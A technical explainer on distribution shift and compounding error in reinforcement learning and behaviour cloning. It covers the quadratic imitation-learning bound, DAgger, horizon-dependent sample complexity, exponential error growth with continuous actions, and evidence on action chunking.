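# Out-of-distribution failures in reinforcement learning and supervised learning

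## What is different about testing a policy and testing a classifier on new conditions?

Machine-learning systems learn from data gathered under one set of conditions and then work under another, for example after someone replaces a camera, when winter comes, or when a company starts selling in a new country. Researchers call this difference *distribution shift*, and conditions outside the range of the training data *out-of-distribution* (OOD). Most learned models get worse under some shifts, but the decline takes different forms in supervised learning and reinforcement learning (RL). Supervised learning fits a model to examples labelled with the right answer, while RL improves a model's behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

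A neural network can learn to classify photographs from a car's windscreen camera as "bends left", "straight" or "bends right". People label a few thousand photographs, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels, using a *loss function* to score each mismatch. Engineers then test the classifier on photographs they kept back and count the errors. Mislabelling one photograph does not change the next one.

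Now let the network steer. It has become a *policy*, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The standard description of the problem is the *Markov decision process*, which Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define by five parts. For the car they would be:

- the possible states (position, speed, heading, surrounding traffic);
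- the possible actions (steering angles);
- a reward function (say, a point for every second in lane);
- the transition dynamics, which give the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state;
- a distribution over starting states.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. When a policy sees the state through a camera, which shows only part of it, the problem is *partially observable*, and its definition includes an extra function that turns states into images. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the *horizon* (written T or H) is the number of decisions in it. The *return* is the total reward collected, sometimes with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ.

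The last basic term is the *state distribution*: how often each situation occurs when a given policy runs. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it, in discounted form, as

$$d_\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(S_t = s),$$

where the probability depends on the starting states, the dynamics and the policy π together. Two invented drivers show how much the policy matters. Each second, a careful driver drifts from the centre of the lane to the edge with probability 1% and, once at the edge, gets back with probability 50%. Over a long drive it spends 0.01/(0.01 + 0.50), or about 2%, of its time at the edge. A sloppy driver drifts with probability 10% and recovers with probability 10%, so it spends half its time there. Road, car and camera are identical. Yet photographs from the careful driver's car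 would include only about 2 edge views in every 100, and the sloppy driver has to steer from such views half the time.

### The two objectives

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, put the two training problems side by side. Supervised learning looks for the predictor f with the lowest average loss on n examples:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f, x_i, y_i), \qquad (x_i, y_i) \sim \mathcal{D}.$$

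RL looks for the policy with the highest average return over n episodes, each a sequence of states **s**:

$$\hat \pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\mathbf{s}^i), \qquad \mathbf{s}^i \sim \mathcal{D}_\pi.$$

In supervised learning, choosing another predictor changes the loss on each example but not the data distribution D. Choosing another policy in RL changes the distribution from which the episodes come, while the reward function R stays fixed.

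Engineers can use a set of labelled photographs to test any classifier, including those built after the photographs were taken, but recorded drives directly measure the performance of only the original driver. Engineers can still run a new policy on the recorded frames and compare its steering with the original driver's, which is called *open-loop evaluation*. To find out where the new policy would have taken the car, they need *closed-loop evaluation*, in which the policy's actions determine the inputs that follow.

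Wang and colleagues note that, for a policy fixed in advance, the average return over n episodes lies within c√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ, where c is the width of the range of possible returns. With returns on a 100-point scale and 1,000 episodes, that is about 4.3 points at 95% confidence. The guarantee does not hold if training used those same episodes to select the policy. Supervised learning has the same problem, which it avoids by setting some examples aside before training. In RL, nobody can collect a policy's episodes before the policy exists, so a clean test requires freezing the policy and running new episodes.

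The contrast is less absolute than it looks from the formulas. In a simulator, one can draw all the random numbers for an episode before it starts. Their distribution stays the same whichever policy is tested, so a new policy only changes the score on each draw, much as a new classifier changes the loss on each photograph. Wang and colleagues use this to extend guarantees from supervised learning to reinforcement learning. They have to assume that small changes in state or action have only limited effects on what follows, which may not hold for a car close to a kerb.

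### Where the shift comes from

A policy's inputs can change because the environment changes, because the policy's own actions lead to new states, or because training keeps changing the data.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five parts of the interaction that can differ between training and use. For a self-driving car, these might be the starting conditions (a new town), the observation mechanism (a tilted camera), the dynamics (ice), the reward (passengers who have come to dislike hard braking) and the policy's implementation (a network compressed to fit a cheaper chip). A road-image classifier can also encounter the new town, the tilted camera and the cheaper chip, but ice affects it only if it is visible in the images.

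Changes to these parts also have different effects. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that if only the reward changes, a fixed policy visits the same states but earns different rewards, whereas a change in dynamics alters the states it visits. Robustness to one change is also poor evidence of robustness to another. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results on Adroit, a set of simulated robot-hand tasks. Policies trained with a method called PIE-G succeeded about 86% of the time in training conditions, 60% after heavy changes of colour and 16% after heavy changes of camera view. For a rival method, SGQN, the figures were 89%, 32% and 51%. (The training figures are estimates read off published curves.) PIE-G therefore did better under the colour changes, and SGQN under the camera changes. The categories of change are themselves partly a matter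 of convention, since Wibowo and colleagues file weather that stays constant through an episode under starting conditions, while Kirk and colleagues file it under observation.

A change in dynamics, unlike a change in appearance, may not be visible in any single input. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, give the example of simulated robots that observe only the position and velocity of each joint. If the experimenter alters gravity or friction, an observation from the altered world can be identical to one from the original, yet the best action differs. A network without memory has to respond the same way to both, so it cannot be optimal in both worlds. It needs either the physical parameter itself or a history of recent observations and actions from which to infer it. Irpan and Song contrast this with image classification,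 where people assume that a picture has one correct label. That assumption fits most image benchmarks, but it can fail, for example when a change in the traffic code gives an unchanged road sign a new meaning.

Two changes can also cancel out in what the agent observes. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent begins 70% of its episodes on the left and the rest on the right, and an accurate camera shows which side it is on. Later, only 30% of episodes begin on the left, but the camera image is also mirrored, so the agent still observes "left" 70% of the time. A monitor that checked only the camera feed would detect no change until the agent moved and the image shifted the wrong way.

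In **policy-induced shift**, the world stays the same and the model's own actions produce the unfamiliar inputs. The simplest example is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy by supervised learning on an expert's recorded actions. The policy is trained on the expert's state distribution but tested on its own. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) describes this mismatch as a double loss, because a bad action loses reward immediately and also shifts the data on which later actions depend, so errors can compound over the horizon. The sloppy driver above would face this mismatch if it had learned from recordings of the careful driver.

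An RL agent that trains on its own episodes (*on-policy data*) has an advantage while the environment stays the same, because its latest training data comes from nearly the same policy that engineers test. The advantage shrinks when the environment changes. One wrong turn on ice can leave the car at an angle that no training episode contained, and from there the shift in the environment and the shift in the states the car reaches make each other worse.

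Wibowo and colleagues use the term "distributional shift" only for a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the interaction. They treat the gap between a recorded dataset and the states a learned policy reaches as a consequence of learning instead. Their usage helps trace a failure to its cause. But when the car is at the lane's edge, the network has to respond to an image unlike its training images, however the car got there, and the older, broader usage reflects this.

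**Shift during training.** A classifier usually trains on one fixed dataset, but an RL agent's data changes as the agent improves. A random policy only explores states near the start, and better policies reach further. Igl and colleagues add that the training targets also change, because many algorithms train a *value function*, which estimates the return to expect from a situation. The correct estimate changes whenever the policy does.

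Igl and colleagues used supervised learning to test whether changes in the data early in training have a lasting effect, because there they could alter the data without also altering exploration. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for 2,500 passes. During the first 1,000, they used either a small subset that gradually grew to full size, wrong labels that they gradually corrected, or wrong labels that they redrew at every pass. The last 1,500 passes used the complete, correct data. Final accuracy on the training images hardly suffered, but accuracy on test images was markedly lower in all three cases and did not recover. This is evidence by analogy, and the disturbances only loosely resemble those of RL, but it shows that a model can fit good data well and still generalise worse because of the data it saw earlier.

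### Training signal and use

The phrase "RL versus supervised learning" conflates what signal trained the model with whether the model's outputs affect its later inputs, but these can vary independently.

| Training signal | Single answer | Loop with surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels** | Image classifier: its answer has no effect on the next photograph | Behaviour-cloned driver: it trains on an expert's states and runs on its own |
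| **Reward** | Contextual bandit: its choice decides which reward it receives, and the next case arrives regardless | Game-playing agent: its moves decide both the rewards and the positions that follow |

A *contextual bandit* is a system that receives a case, picks one option and gets a reward for that option only, like a website choosing a headline for each visitor. The website gets no data on how that visitor would have responded to the other headlines, so its training data depend on its choices, even though its stream of visitors does not. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) treat this problem as a step between simpler bandit problems and full RL. They consider the theory of contextual bandits essentially complete, but do not say the same of RL. Treating a classifier's data as independent of its outputs is an idealisation,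 since some deployed classifiers shape their later data, as when a lending model determines who gets to build a credit history.

Researchers can turn a classification task into a reinforcement learning task. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) did this in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* by hiding handwritten digits behind a mask. Their agent started in the centre, uncovered a small window with each move and guessed the digit as it went. Even with 10,000 training images, the agent did worse on new digits than on training digits, and it overfitted more than a baseline that received the whole image. They attribute this to each image now corresponding to many partly masked ones.

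Different stages of language model training belong in different cells. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) describes pre-training on web text as behaviour cloning, in which the model learns to reproduce what people wrote. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) does the same with written example answers. RL from human preferences replaces the examples with a reward, but the survey classes it as a degenerate decision process with horizon T = 1: the model receives a prompt and gives one response, and the episode ends. That makes it close to a contextual bandit. In what the survey calls *agentic* RL, the model calls tools or moves through an environment and receives new observations after each step. Only this kind of training has a horizon longer than one in this sense.

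A chatbot's answer also counts as one step only if the whole response is treated as a single action. The model produces the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it, so at the token level even a chatbot answering one question works in a loop with its own output. The same trained network may also answer single questions in one use and operate a web browser in another. When a study reports that an RL-trained language model beats a fine-tuned one on new tasks, it has compared training signals, but readers have to check the evaluation to see whether it also tested either model in a loop.

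### New samples and new conditions

Both fields measure generalisation by the gap between training and test performance. For a classifier, Kirk and colleagues define the *generalisation gap* as the average loss on test data minus the average loss on training data. For a policy, it is the average return in the training environments minus the average return in the test environments. A gap of zero doesn't prove good performance, since a policy that acts at random scores equally badly in training and test environments.

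The gap between training and test performance means different things depending on how the test conditions relate to the training conditions. Irpan and Song distinguish *out-of-sample* error, on new draws from the training distribution, from *out-of-distribution* error, on draws from another distribution, and state that they study only the first. Much of the RL literature does the same, though not always explicitly. In Procgen, a widely used suite of video games with levels generated from random seeds, the standard protocol trains an agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full range of levels, so the test levels are new but come from the same generator. Other benchmarks train on the generator's full range except for a few held-out seeds. Kirk and colleagues think this tests for little beyond memorisation, though it improved on the older practice of testing agents in the same environment they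 were trained in.

The terminology is also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues divide errors into *intrinsic* ones, which come from the randomness of a finite sample, and *external* ones, which come from a changed environment. They class the gap in CoinRun, one of these generated games, as mostly external, although they note that the difficulty settings of its training and test levels come from the same distribution. It is an out-of-sample gap by Irpan and Song's definitions.

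Training on a wider variety of the same kind of conditions often closes the gap between performance on training conditions and on new ones. When Zhang, Ballas and Pineau trained agents to swing up a simulated two-link pendulum, around 10 random starting seeds were enough for good performance on new seeds. On a harder task, throwing a ball into one of five possible goal boxes, agents still overfitted with 100 seeds.

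True OOD tests are rarer, and they cover some changes better than others. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 can vary the state, 29 the observations and only 19 the dynamics. They attribute the difference to engineering, because redrawing a scene is easier than building a physics engine with adjustable laws. Changes in dynamics, which may not be visible in any single input, are therefore among those that benchmarks are least equipped to test.

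Kirk and colleagues use the term *combinatorial interpolation* for a case between a fresh sample and a wholly new condition. For example, a car trained on dry motorways and wet town streets might be tested on a wet motorway. Its performance there depends on whether training taught it to treat surface and road type as separate factors. Ice is a wholly new condition if the training generator produces only dry roads. A million more generated towns would narrow the gap between the car's performance on training towns and on unseen ones, but would give it no practice on ice.

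## How do small errors grow when a policy chooses its own next inputs?

When a mistake takes a policy outside its training data, the policy is more likely to make another, which takes it further outside. Researchers call this *compounding error*. They have studied it most closely in behaviour cloning, where they can easily compare how often the learner disagrees with the expert on the expert's recorded states with how much worse than the expert it performs when it runs by itself.

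If a cloned driver chooses a different action from the expert on 1% of held-out frames, how many mistakes could it make over a drive of 100 decisions?

### The quadratic bound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a theorem that Ross and Bagnell had proved a year earlier. Let every decision carry a cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of running policy π for T decisions. Let ε be the chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

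$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where π* is the expert and π̂ the learner. A classifier that errs with probability ε on each of T unrelated photographs makes Tε mistakes on average. The policy's extra cost can be T times as large.

If the expert and the learner drive identical cars from the same starting point, and every random event turns out the same for both, the cars pass through the same states and incur the same costs until the learner first chooses a different action from the expert. All of the extra cost therefore comes from that first disagreement onwards. Until then, the learner is still in states that the expert visits, where ε describes it correctly.

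Let ε_t be the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at decision t on the expert's states. These chances sum to Tε over the whole drive, so the chance of at least one disagreement is at most Tε. After a disagreement, the learner may be in states about which ε gives no information, so the proof has to allow for a cost of 1 at every remaining decision, or at most T in total. Multiplying the two bounds gives T²ε.

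If the chance of error is the same at every decision, the first mistake tends to come partway through the drive, and the same argument gives a smaller bound of εT(T+1)/2. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is 50.5, compared with 100 for the full bound. The expected extra cost can reach the full bound when the errors are concentrated at the start. For example, an average error rate of 0.1% over 100 decisions could mean a 10% chance of a wrong turn at the first junction and perfect driving otherwise. If the wrong road adds a cost of 1 per decision and never rejoins the route, the expected extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is exactly T²ε. For 100 unrelated decisions at the same error rate, it would be 0.1.

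A less extreme example comes from Kääriäinen in 2006. A model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. In training it receives the correct previous item, and in use it receives its own previous prediction. With an error rate of ε in training, the expected number of mistakes over T items, as Ross and colleagues quote it, is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

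For ε = 0.01 and T = 100 this gives about 28.7 mistakes. If every input were correct, there would be 1.

This formula exactly describes the errors of a model that labels each character of a text as inside or outside quotation marks, using only its previous label and the current character. At each step, it has a probability ε = 1% of missing a quotation mark or detecting one that isn't there. Every later label is then wrong too, until a second slip flips the labels back. The chance that label t is wrong is (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2, which is 1% for the first character, 9% for the tenth, 32% for the fiftieth and 43% for the hundredth. Adding these chances over all the characters gives the formula. The total grows roughly quadratically at first and then almost linearly, because even after many slips each label is still right about half the time.

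The labeller has a 1% chance of making a new mistake whether its previous label was right or wrong, so the damage comes only from carrying old mistakes forward. A car also carries old mistakes forward, and the view from the lane's edge may raise its error rate too. The T²ε bound covers both problems because it allows for a mistake at every step after the first one.

### Recovery, and asking the expert again

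That worst-case allowance is too pessimistic for many tasks. A driver who drifts towards the kerb can usually steer back. Ross and colleagues capture this with a number u: the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Later authors call this quantity the *recoverability* of the task. With it they prove

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

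The proof compares hybrid drivers in which the learner makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. Increasing t by one changes who makes a single decision. This adds at most u to the total loss, and only if the learner and the expert disagree on that decision. Going from t = 0 to t = T takes T such steps, so the total increase is at most uTε.

The careful driver in the earlier example had a 50% chance each second of getting back from the lane's edge, so a single lapse leads to about two seconds at the edge. With u = 2, ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 2. On a cliff road, where no expert can undo the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

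The symbol ε means different things in the two bounds. In the T²ε bound, it is the error rate on the expert's states, which engineers can estimate from recordings. In the uTε bound, it is the error rate on *the learner's own* states, which they can measure only by running the learner. The two rates can be far apart, as the quotation labeller shows. An expert who took over would get every later label right, so u = 1. But over 100 characters the labeller's error rate on its own inputs is 28.7%, so uTε is 28.7 mistakes, the same number as before. The linear bound is no improvement unless engineers first make the learner accurate in the states it reaches by itself.

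DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues propose for doing that:

1. Record the expert driving and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy drive and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

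After N rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation. Optionally, the expert can make some of the decisions during early rounds, because a barely trained policy reaches states that a better one would never visit. In practice, the version without this option often worked best.

DAgger's guarantee comes from *online learning*, the theory of learners that must commit to a choice before they find out how it will be scored. In round i, DAgger's policy is scored on the states it has just reached. The *regret* is the gap between the average loss of these successive policies and ε_N, the lowest average loss that any single policy could have achieved on all the collected data. For a strongly convex loss, retraining on everything collected so far shrinks the average regret towards zero at a rate of roughly 1/N. So at least one policy in the sequence must have a loss close to ε_N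 on its own states. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, that policy's total cost is at most J(π*) + uTε_N plus a constant.

ε_N can still be large. If the network cannot represent what the expert would do from a half-spun car, collecting more half-spun cars will not help. The theorem also assumes unlimited driving in each round, and with only a few drives per round the number of rounds in the guarantee rises to the order of u²T². The convexity assumption does not hold for the loss of a neural network as a function of its weights. Still, Ross and colleagues report that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a 3D racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

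DAgger is still supervised learning, because the expert labels every example. But the learner trains on states it reaches itself, as an on-policy RL agent does.

### Does behaviour cloning really need so much data?

DAgger's most demanding requirement is an expert who is available in every round. For over a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard theoretical reason for accepting this requirement. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) accept the bound but dispute that it justifies the requirement. They ask how many demonstrations a learner needs, whereas the bound limits how much performance a learner can lose at a given error rate.

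The usual answer came in two steps. Standard learning theory limits the error rate per decision after n demonstrations, and the T²ε bound converts that rate into a limit on total loss. Neither step can be improved on its own, but each has a different learner as its worst case. For example, suppose two cloned drivers both disagree with the expert on 1% of decisions, over drives of 100 decisions. Driver A makes one mistake in every drive. Driver B makes no mistakes in 99 drives out of 100 and gets every decision wrong in the other. If a mistake can ruin everything after it, A can lose up to 100 points per drive, while B loses at most 1 on average. But A is very easy to detect, because it disagrees with the expert in every demonstration.

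This suggests counting drives instead of decisions. Let p be the fraction of the expert's drives on which a candidate policy would disagree at least once. A candidate agrees with all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If training chooses among |Π| candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate that fits all the demonstrations has

$$p \le \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

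With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, p is at most 1.7%. A disagreement adds at most 100 to the cost of a drive, so the expected extra cost is at most 1.7. If we instead use the same 1.7% as the per-decision error rate in the older argument and multiply by T², we get a bound of 168, which is useless because the cost cannot exceed 100.

This simple version works only if the learner fits the demonstrations perfectly. If it fails to match even a small fraction of decisions, the mismatches may be scattered one to a drive, as with driver A, and the extra factor of T comes back. Foster and colleagues avoid this by using the *log loss*, which gives each decision a penalty of log(1/q), where q is the probability the learner gave to the expert's action. The sum of these penalties over a drive measures how improbable the expert's whole sequence of actions was under the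 learner's policy, so training scores entire trajectories even though it adds up single decisions. The guarantee then weakens only gradually when training falls a little short of the optimum. People already use log loss to train language models.

Their rates below give the shortfall in reward after n demonstrations from a deterministic expert, leaving out constants. R is the largest total reward possible in an episode. With *dense* rewards of up to 1 per decision, R equals the horizon T. With *sparse* rewards, such as a single point for arriving, R does not grow with T. Π_t is the set of candidate rules for decision t.

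| | Same parameters at every step | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards | R log\|Π\| / n | T R log(max\|Π_t\|) / n |
| Dense rewards (R = T) | T log\|Π\| / n | T² log(max\|Π_t\|) / n |

Almost all practical systems use the same network at every step, so they belong in the left-hand column. In that setting, behaviour cloning needs a number of demonstrations proportional to T, which people had thought possible only with an expert available to query during training. DAgger's corresponding rate is uT log|Π|/n, which is better only if u is well below 1. No interactive method can do better on every problem. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than the order of T/n, even when it can consult the expert and mistakes are easy to undo.

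Interaction with the expert can help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In one example, an episode has only two decisions. The expert's first decision is random in a complicated way and very hard to imitate, but the correction at the second decision is simple. A learner that has only recordings of the expert must master the first decision, while one trained with DAgger can get it wrong and learn to correct it at the second.

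All of this assumes that some candidate policy matches the expert exactly, an assumption called *realisability*. I would not expect a camera-only network to satisfy it when the human driver also hears a siren or remembers a sign from two streets back. If the best available candidate still disagrees with the expert at a rate ε_apx per decision, behaviour cloning that minimises the number of mismatches can fall short of the expert's total reward by up to the order of RTε_apx. With dense rewards, this shortfall again grows as T². Log loss avoids the extra factor of T only if the best candidate's closeness to the expert is measured more strictly.

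The experiments have realisability built in. Foster and colleagues used neural networks as experts, then trained imitators with the same architecture from fresh random weights. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps on Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, and on the Atari game Beamrider, rescaling rewards so that the expert's total stayed at about 1. For a given number of demonstrations, the imitator's shortfall barely changed with the horizon on Walker2d, and in Beamrider it shrank slightly. (On an unscaled reward, a constant relative shortfall corresponds to linear growth.)

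The shortfall did grow in two other tasks, mildly in a lane-changing game and markedly in completing sequences of nested brackets. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer tasks requiring a more complicated expert. They found that a rough measure of network complexity, based on the size of the weights, rose along with the shortfall. That fits the theory, in which log|Π| would have to grow too, but it is a correlation over two tasks. The results show that long episodes alone need not ruin behaviour cloning, but they are weaker evidence about imitating people.

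People do not always act the same way in the same situation, and when the expert is random, the quadratic dependence on the horizon returns. A mismatch with a random expert may be due to chance, so it does not eliminate a candidate policy as it would with a deterministic expert. The learner has to estimate probabilities instead, and the errors in those estimates shrink only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, n. Under dense rewards, the worst-case shortfall becomes of order T√(log|Π|/n), so keeping it below a fixed amount while the horizon T grows tenfold takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, consulting the expert doesn't avoid this. The dependence becomes linear again if no single action raises or lowers the expected total reward by more than a constant.

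### When actions are continuous

Both analyses so far count an action as either right or wrong, which suits a game controller or a language model choosing its next token. But when the action is a steering angle, 3.1° counts as a mistake if the expert chose 3.0°. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner estimates a smooth function on [0, 1] from n noiseless samples. The learner can reduce its average distance from the true function to about 1/n, but its rate of exact mismatches stays at 100%, so ε = 1 and the T²ε bound is vacuous.

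The natural fix is to measure how far the learner's action is from the expert's and hope that small differences stay small. Simchowitz and colleagues assume conditions that strongly favor this. Their system is *exponentially stable*, both on its own and under the expert's control, which means the effect of any nudge shrinks geometrically. If 90% of the effect carries over from each step to the next, 35% remains after ten steps and about 0.5% after fifty. They also assume that the expert is smooth and deterministic.

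The learner's error can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the system and the expert are both stable. Each error depends on the state, which depends on earlier errors, and this feedback can make the combination of learner and system unstable.

As a toy example in one dimension, let x be a car's offset from the centre of its lane, and suppose the offset halves at each step without steering. System A adds a steering input u to the offset, and system B subtracts it. A's expert steers with u = −0.8x, which shrinks the offset to 0.5x − 0.8x = −0.3x. B's expert steers with u = +0.8x and also ends up at −0.3x. If A's expert steers in system B, the offset becomes 0.5x + 0.8x = 1.3x, so an offset of one centimetre grows to over a metre in 18 steps.

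The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues uses two such pairs, in more dimensions. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Leaving the controls alone would be safe in both, but the construction ensures that this would imitate the expert poorly on the demonstrations. Any smooth policy that imitates the expert well on them destabilises one of the two systems, where its small errors compound.

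In the theorem, the learned policy's error in use is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's own states, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the learned policy is. The factor 1.05^T doubles about every 14 steps, reaching about 130 at T = 100 and 17,000 at T = 200. The value 1.05 comes from this particular construction and is not an estimate for real robots. The result also describes the worst case in a family of problems. In Foster and colleagues' Walker2d experiment, which has continuous actions, the shortfall did not grow.

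The theorem restricts the form of the policy but not the training method, so it applies to both behaviour cloning and RL from a fixed set of recordings, even when the learner is told the cost function. A reward signal does not help here unless the learner can also try actions and observe how the system responds.

The escape routes that Simchowitz and colleagues identify are fairly specific:

- **Spread-out demonstrations.** If the expert's trajectories cover the surrounding states broadly enough, plain behaviour cloning has only limited compounding error. This holds even if the system would be unstable without the expert.
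- **A less simple policy.** The lower bound applies to policies that are smooth, that look only at the current state, and whose randomness (if any) is the same in every state. Dropping any one of these restrictions defeats the construction.
- **Known dynamics.** A learner that knows how the system responds can restrict itself to policies that keep it stable, although finding one may take a great deal of computation.

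If the system may be unstable when left to itself, choosing a different kind of policy no longer helps, because on some problems error grows exponentially for every method that learns only from ordinary expert recordings.

Two popular techniques in robotics produce policies that are not simple enough for the lower bound to apply. A *diffusion policy* generates each action by refining random noise in stages, so its randomness can differ from state to state. *Action chunking* means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out without observing the state in between. In simulations on a stable system designed to be hard, Simchowitz and colleagues found that ordinary behaviour cloning accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and adding chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Applying no control at all produced larger errors at first, but they never accumulated,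 so in the long run it did better than any of the learned policies.

### Why does action chunking work?

A robot can do better by looking less often. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain this through stability in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, and the toy car illustrates it. Suppose the learner has copied A's expert but is driving in system B. If it looks at every step, the offset grows by a factor of 1.3 each time. If it instead looks once, at an offset of x, and plays back the four inputs that A's expert would have used from there (−0.8x, 0.24x, −0.072x and 0.0216x), the offset goes to 1.3x, then 0.41x, 0.28x and 0.12x. The first input still pushes the wrong way, but the later ones are small, and the system's own stability shrinks the offset before the learner reacts to it again.

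Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially whenever the system is stable without feedback. Many robot arms meet this condition from the policy's side, because they take commands such as "move the gripper to this position" and a fast low-level controller does the tracking.

Where the system isn't stable, the training data has to change. Zhang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations and recording how the expert responds. The recordings then include small departures from the ideal path, along with the corrections, in the directions where errors would otherwise grow. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't require repeatedly running the learner and asking the expert what to do. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the method did about as well as more elaborate iterative methods when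 the noise was large enough. On a simulated humanoid, the iterative methods sometimes did worse than adding noise, partly because poor early policies collected unhelpful data.

So chunking can limit compounding error, but that may not be why it helps on real robot tasks. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation based on memory. Human demonstrators rely on memory when they pause, count, or try a second time to line something up before moving on. A typical robot policy receives only the last one or two camera frames, which don't show whether a pause has just begun or has lasted long enough. If the policy chooses a new action at every step, it may hover forever, whereas executing a long chunk makes it finish what it started.

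To separate the explanations, Zeng and colleagues trained diffusion policies that always predicted 15 actions, and varied how many of these the robot executed before observing again. With human demonstrations, success on four simulated tasks peaked at an intermediate number. With scripted or other automated experts whose actions depended only on what the policy could observe, observing after every action was best or close to it. When they added pauses and hidden counters to the scripted expert for one task, assembling a table leg, success again peaked at an intermediate number.

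They then tried to reduce compounding error directly on the table-leg task. If chunking works mainly by limiting this error, teaching the policy to recover from its own mistakes should make long chunks unnecessary. They used a variant of DAgger in which a person marks when a failed attempt went wrong, the simulator resets to that moment, and the expert demonstrates a correction. Starting from 200 demonstrations, they ran three rounds with 40 corrections each. The best chunk length became slightly shorter for policies trained on the memoryless expert, but did not noticeably change for policies trained on the expert with hidden memory. The corrections fixed missed insertions and bad screwing, but not the endless realigning.

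Adding demonstrations had a similarly modest effect, except when there were very few. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the memoryless expert did best when it executed four actions at a time, as the compounding-error account predicts. With 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, the advantage of long chunks had mostly disappeared.

Giving the policy a longer memory made much more difference. With 16 or 20 frames of history, the table-leg policy trained on human demonstrations did best when it executed only one or two actions before taking a new observation. Zeng and colleagues saw the same shift on two physical tasks. In one, a two-armed robot had to shake a single pill out of a bottle. With two frames of history, it succeeded in 50% of trials when it executed two actions at a time and 75% when it executed eight. With eight frames, it succeeded in 90% of trials when it executed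 two actions at a time and 60% when it executed eight. Each percentage comes from 20 trials, so it is rough.

I find this convincing evidence that limited memory is a large part of why chunking helps with human demonstrations. It is weaker evidence that compounding error is unimportant. The correction experiment covers one simulated task, and the corrections for the expert with hidden memory depended on that same memory, so they could not have removed the ambiguity. The policies were also diffusion policies, which Simchowitz and colleagues had found to accumulate less error than ordinary ones. However, Zhang and colleagues found that long chunks helped on a tool-hanging task even with a deterministic expert that used no memory. Zeng and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because there was too little training data, or because the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time and its failures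 were filtered out.

### Which kind of growth to expect

The theorems hold different things fixed, which is one reason why they can look contradictory. Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate on the expert's states, Foster and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations, and Simchowitz and colleagues compare error in use with the smallest distance achievable on the expert's states. With that in mind, the conditions sort roughly like this:

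| Conditions | Growth of the extra cost with horizon T |
|---|---|
| Continuous actions; a stable system with long enough chunks, or demonstrations that cover the surrounding states | No exponential growth |
| Mistakes are cheap to undo, and the learner's error rate *on its own states* is ε | At most uTε |
| Log loss, discrete actions, a deterministic expert within the policy class, shared parameters | At most linear for a given number of demonstrations; constant if total reward does not grow with T |
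| Only the error rate ε on the expert's states is known, and mistakes may be irreversible | Up to T²ε |
| As in the log-loss row, but with a random expert and dense rewards | Up to T/√n, so the demonstrations needed grow as T² |
| Continuous actions, unknown dynamics, narrow demonstrations, and a smooth policy without memory | Exponential in the worst case, even if the system is stable |
| As in the row above, but the system may be unstable without control | Exponential in the worst case for any policy learned from those recordings |

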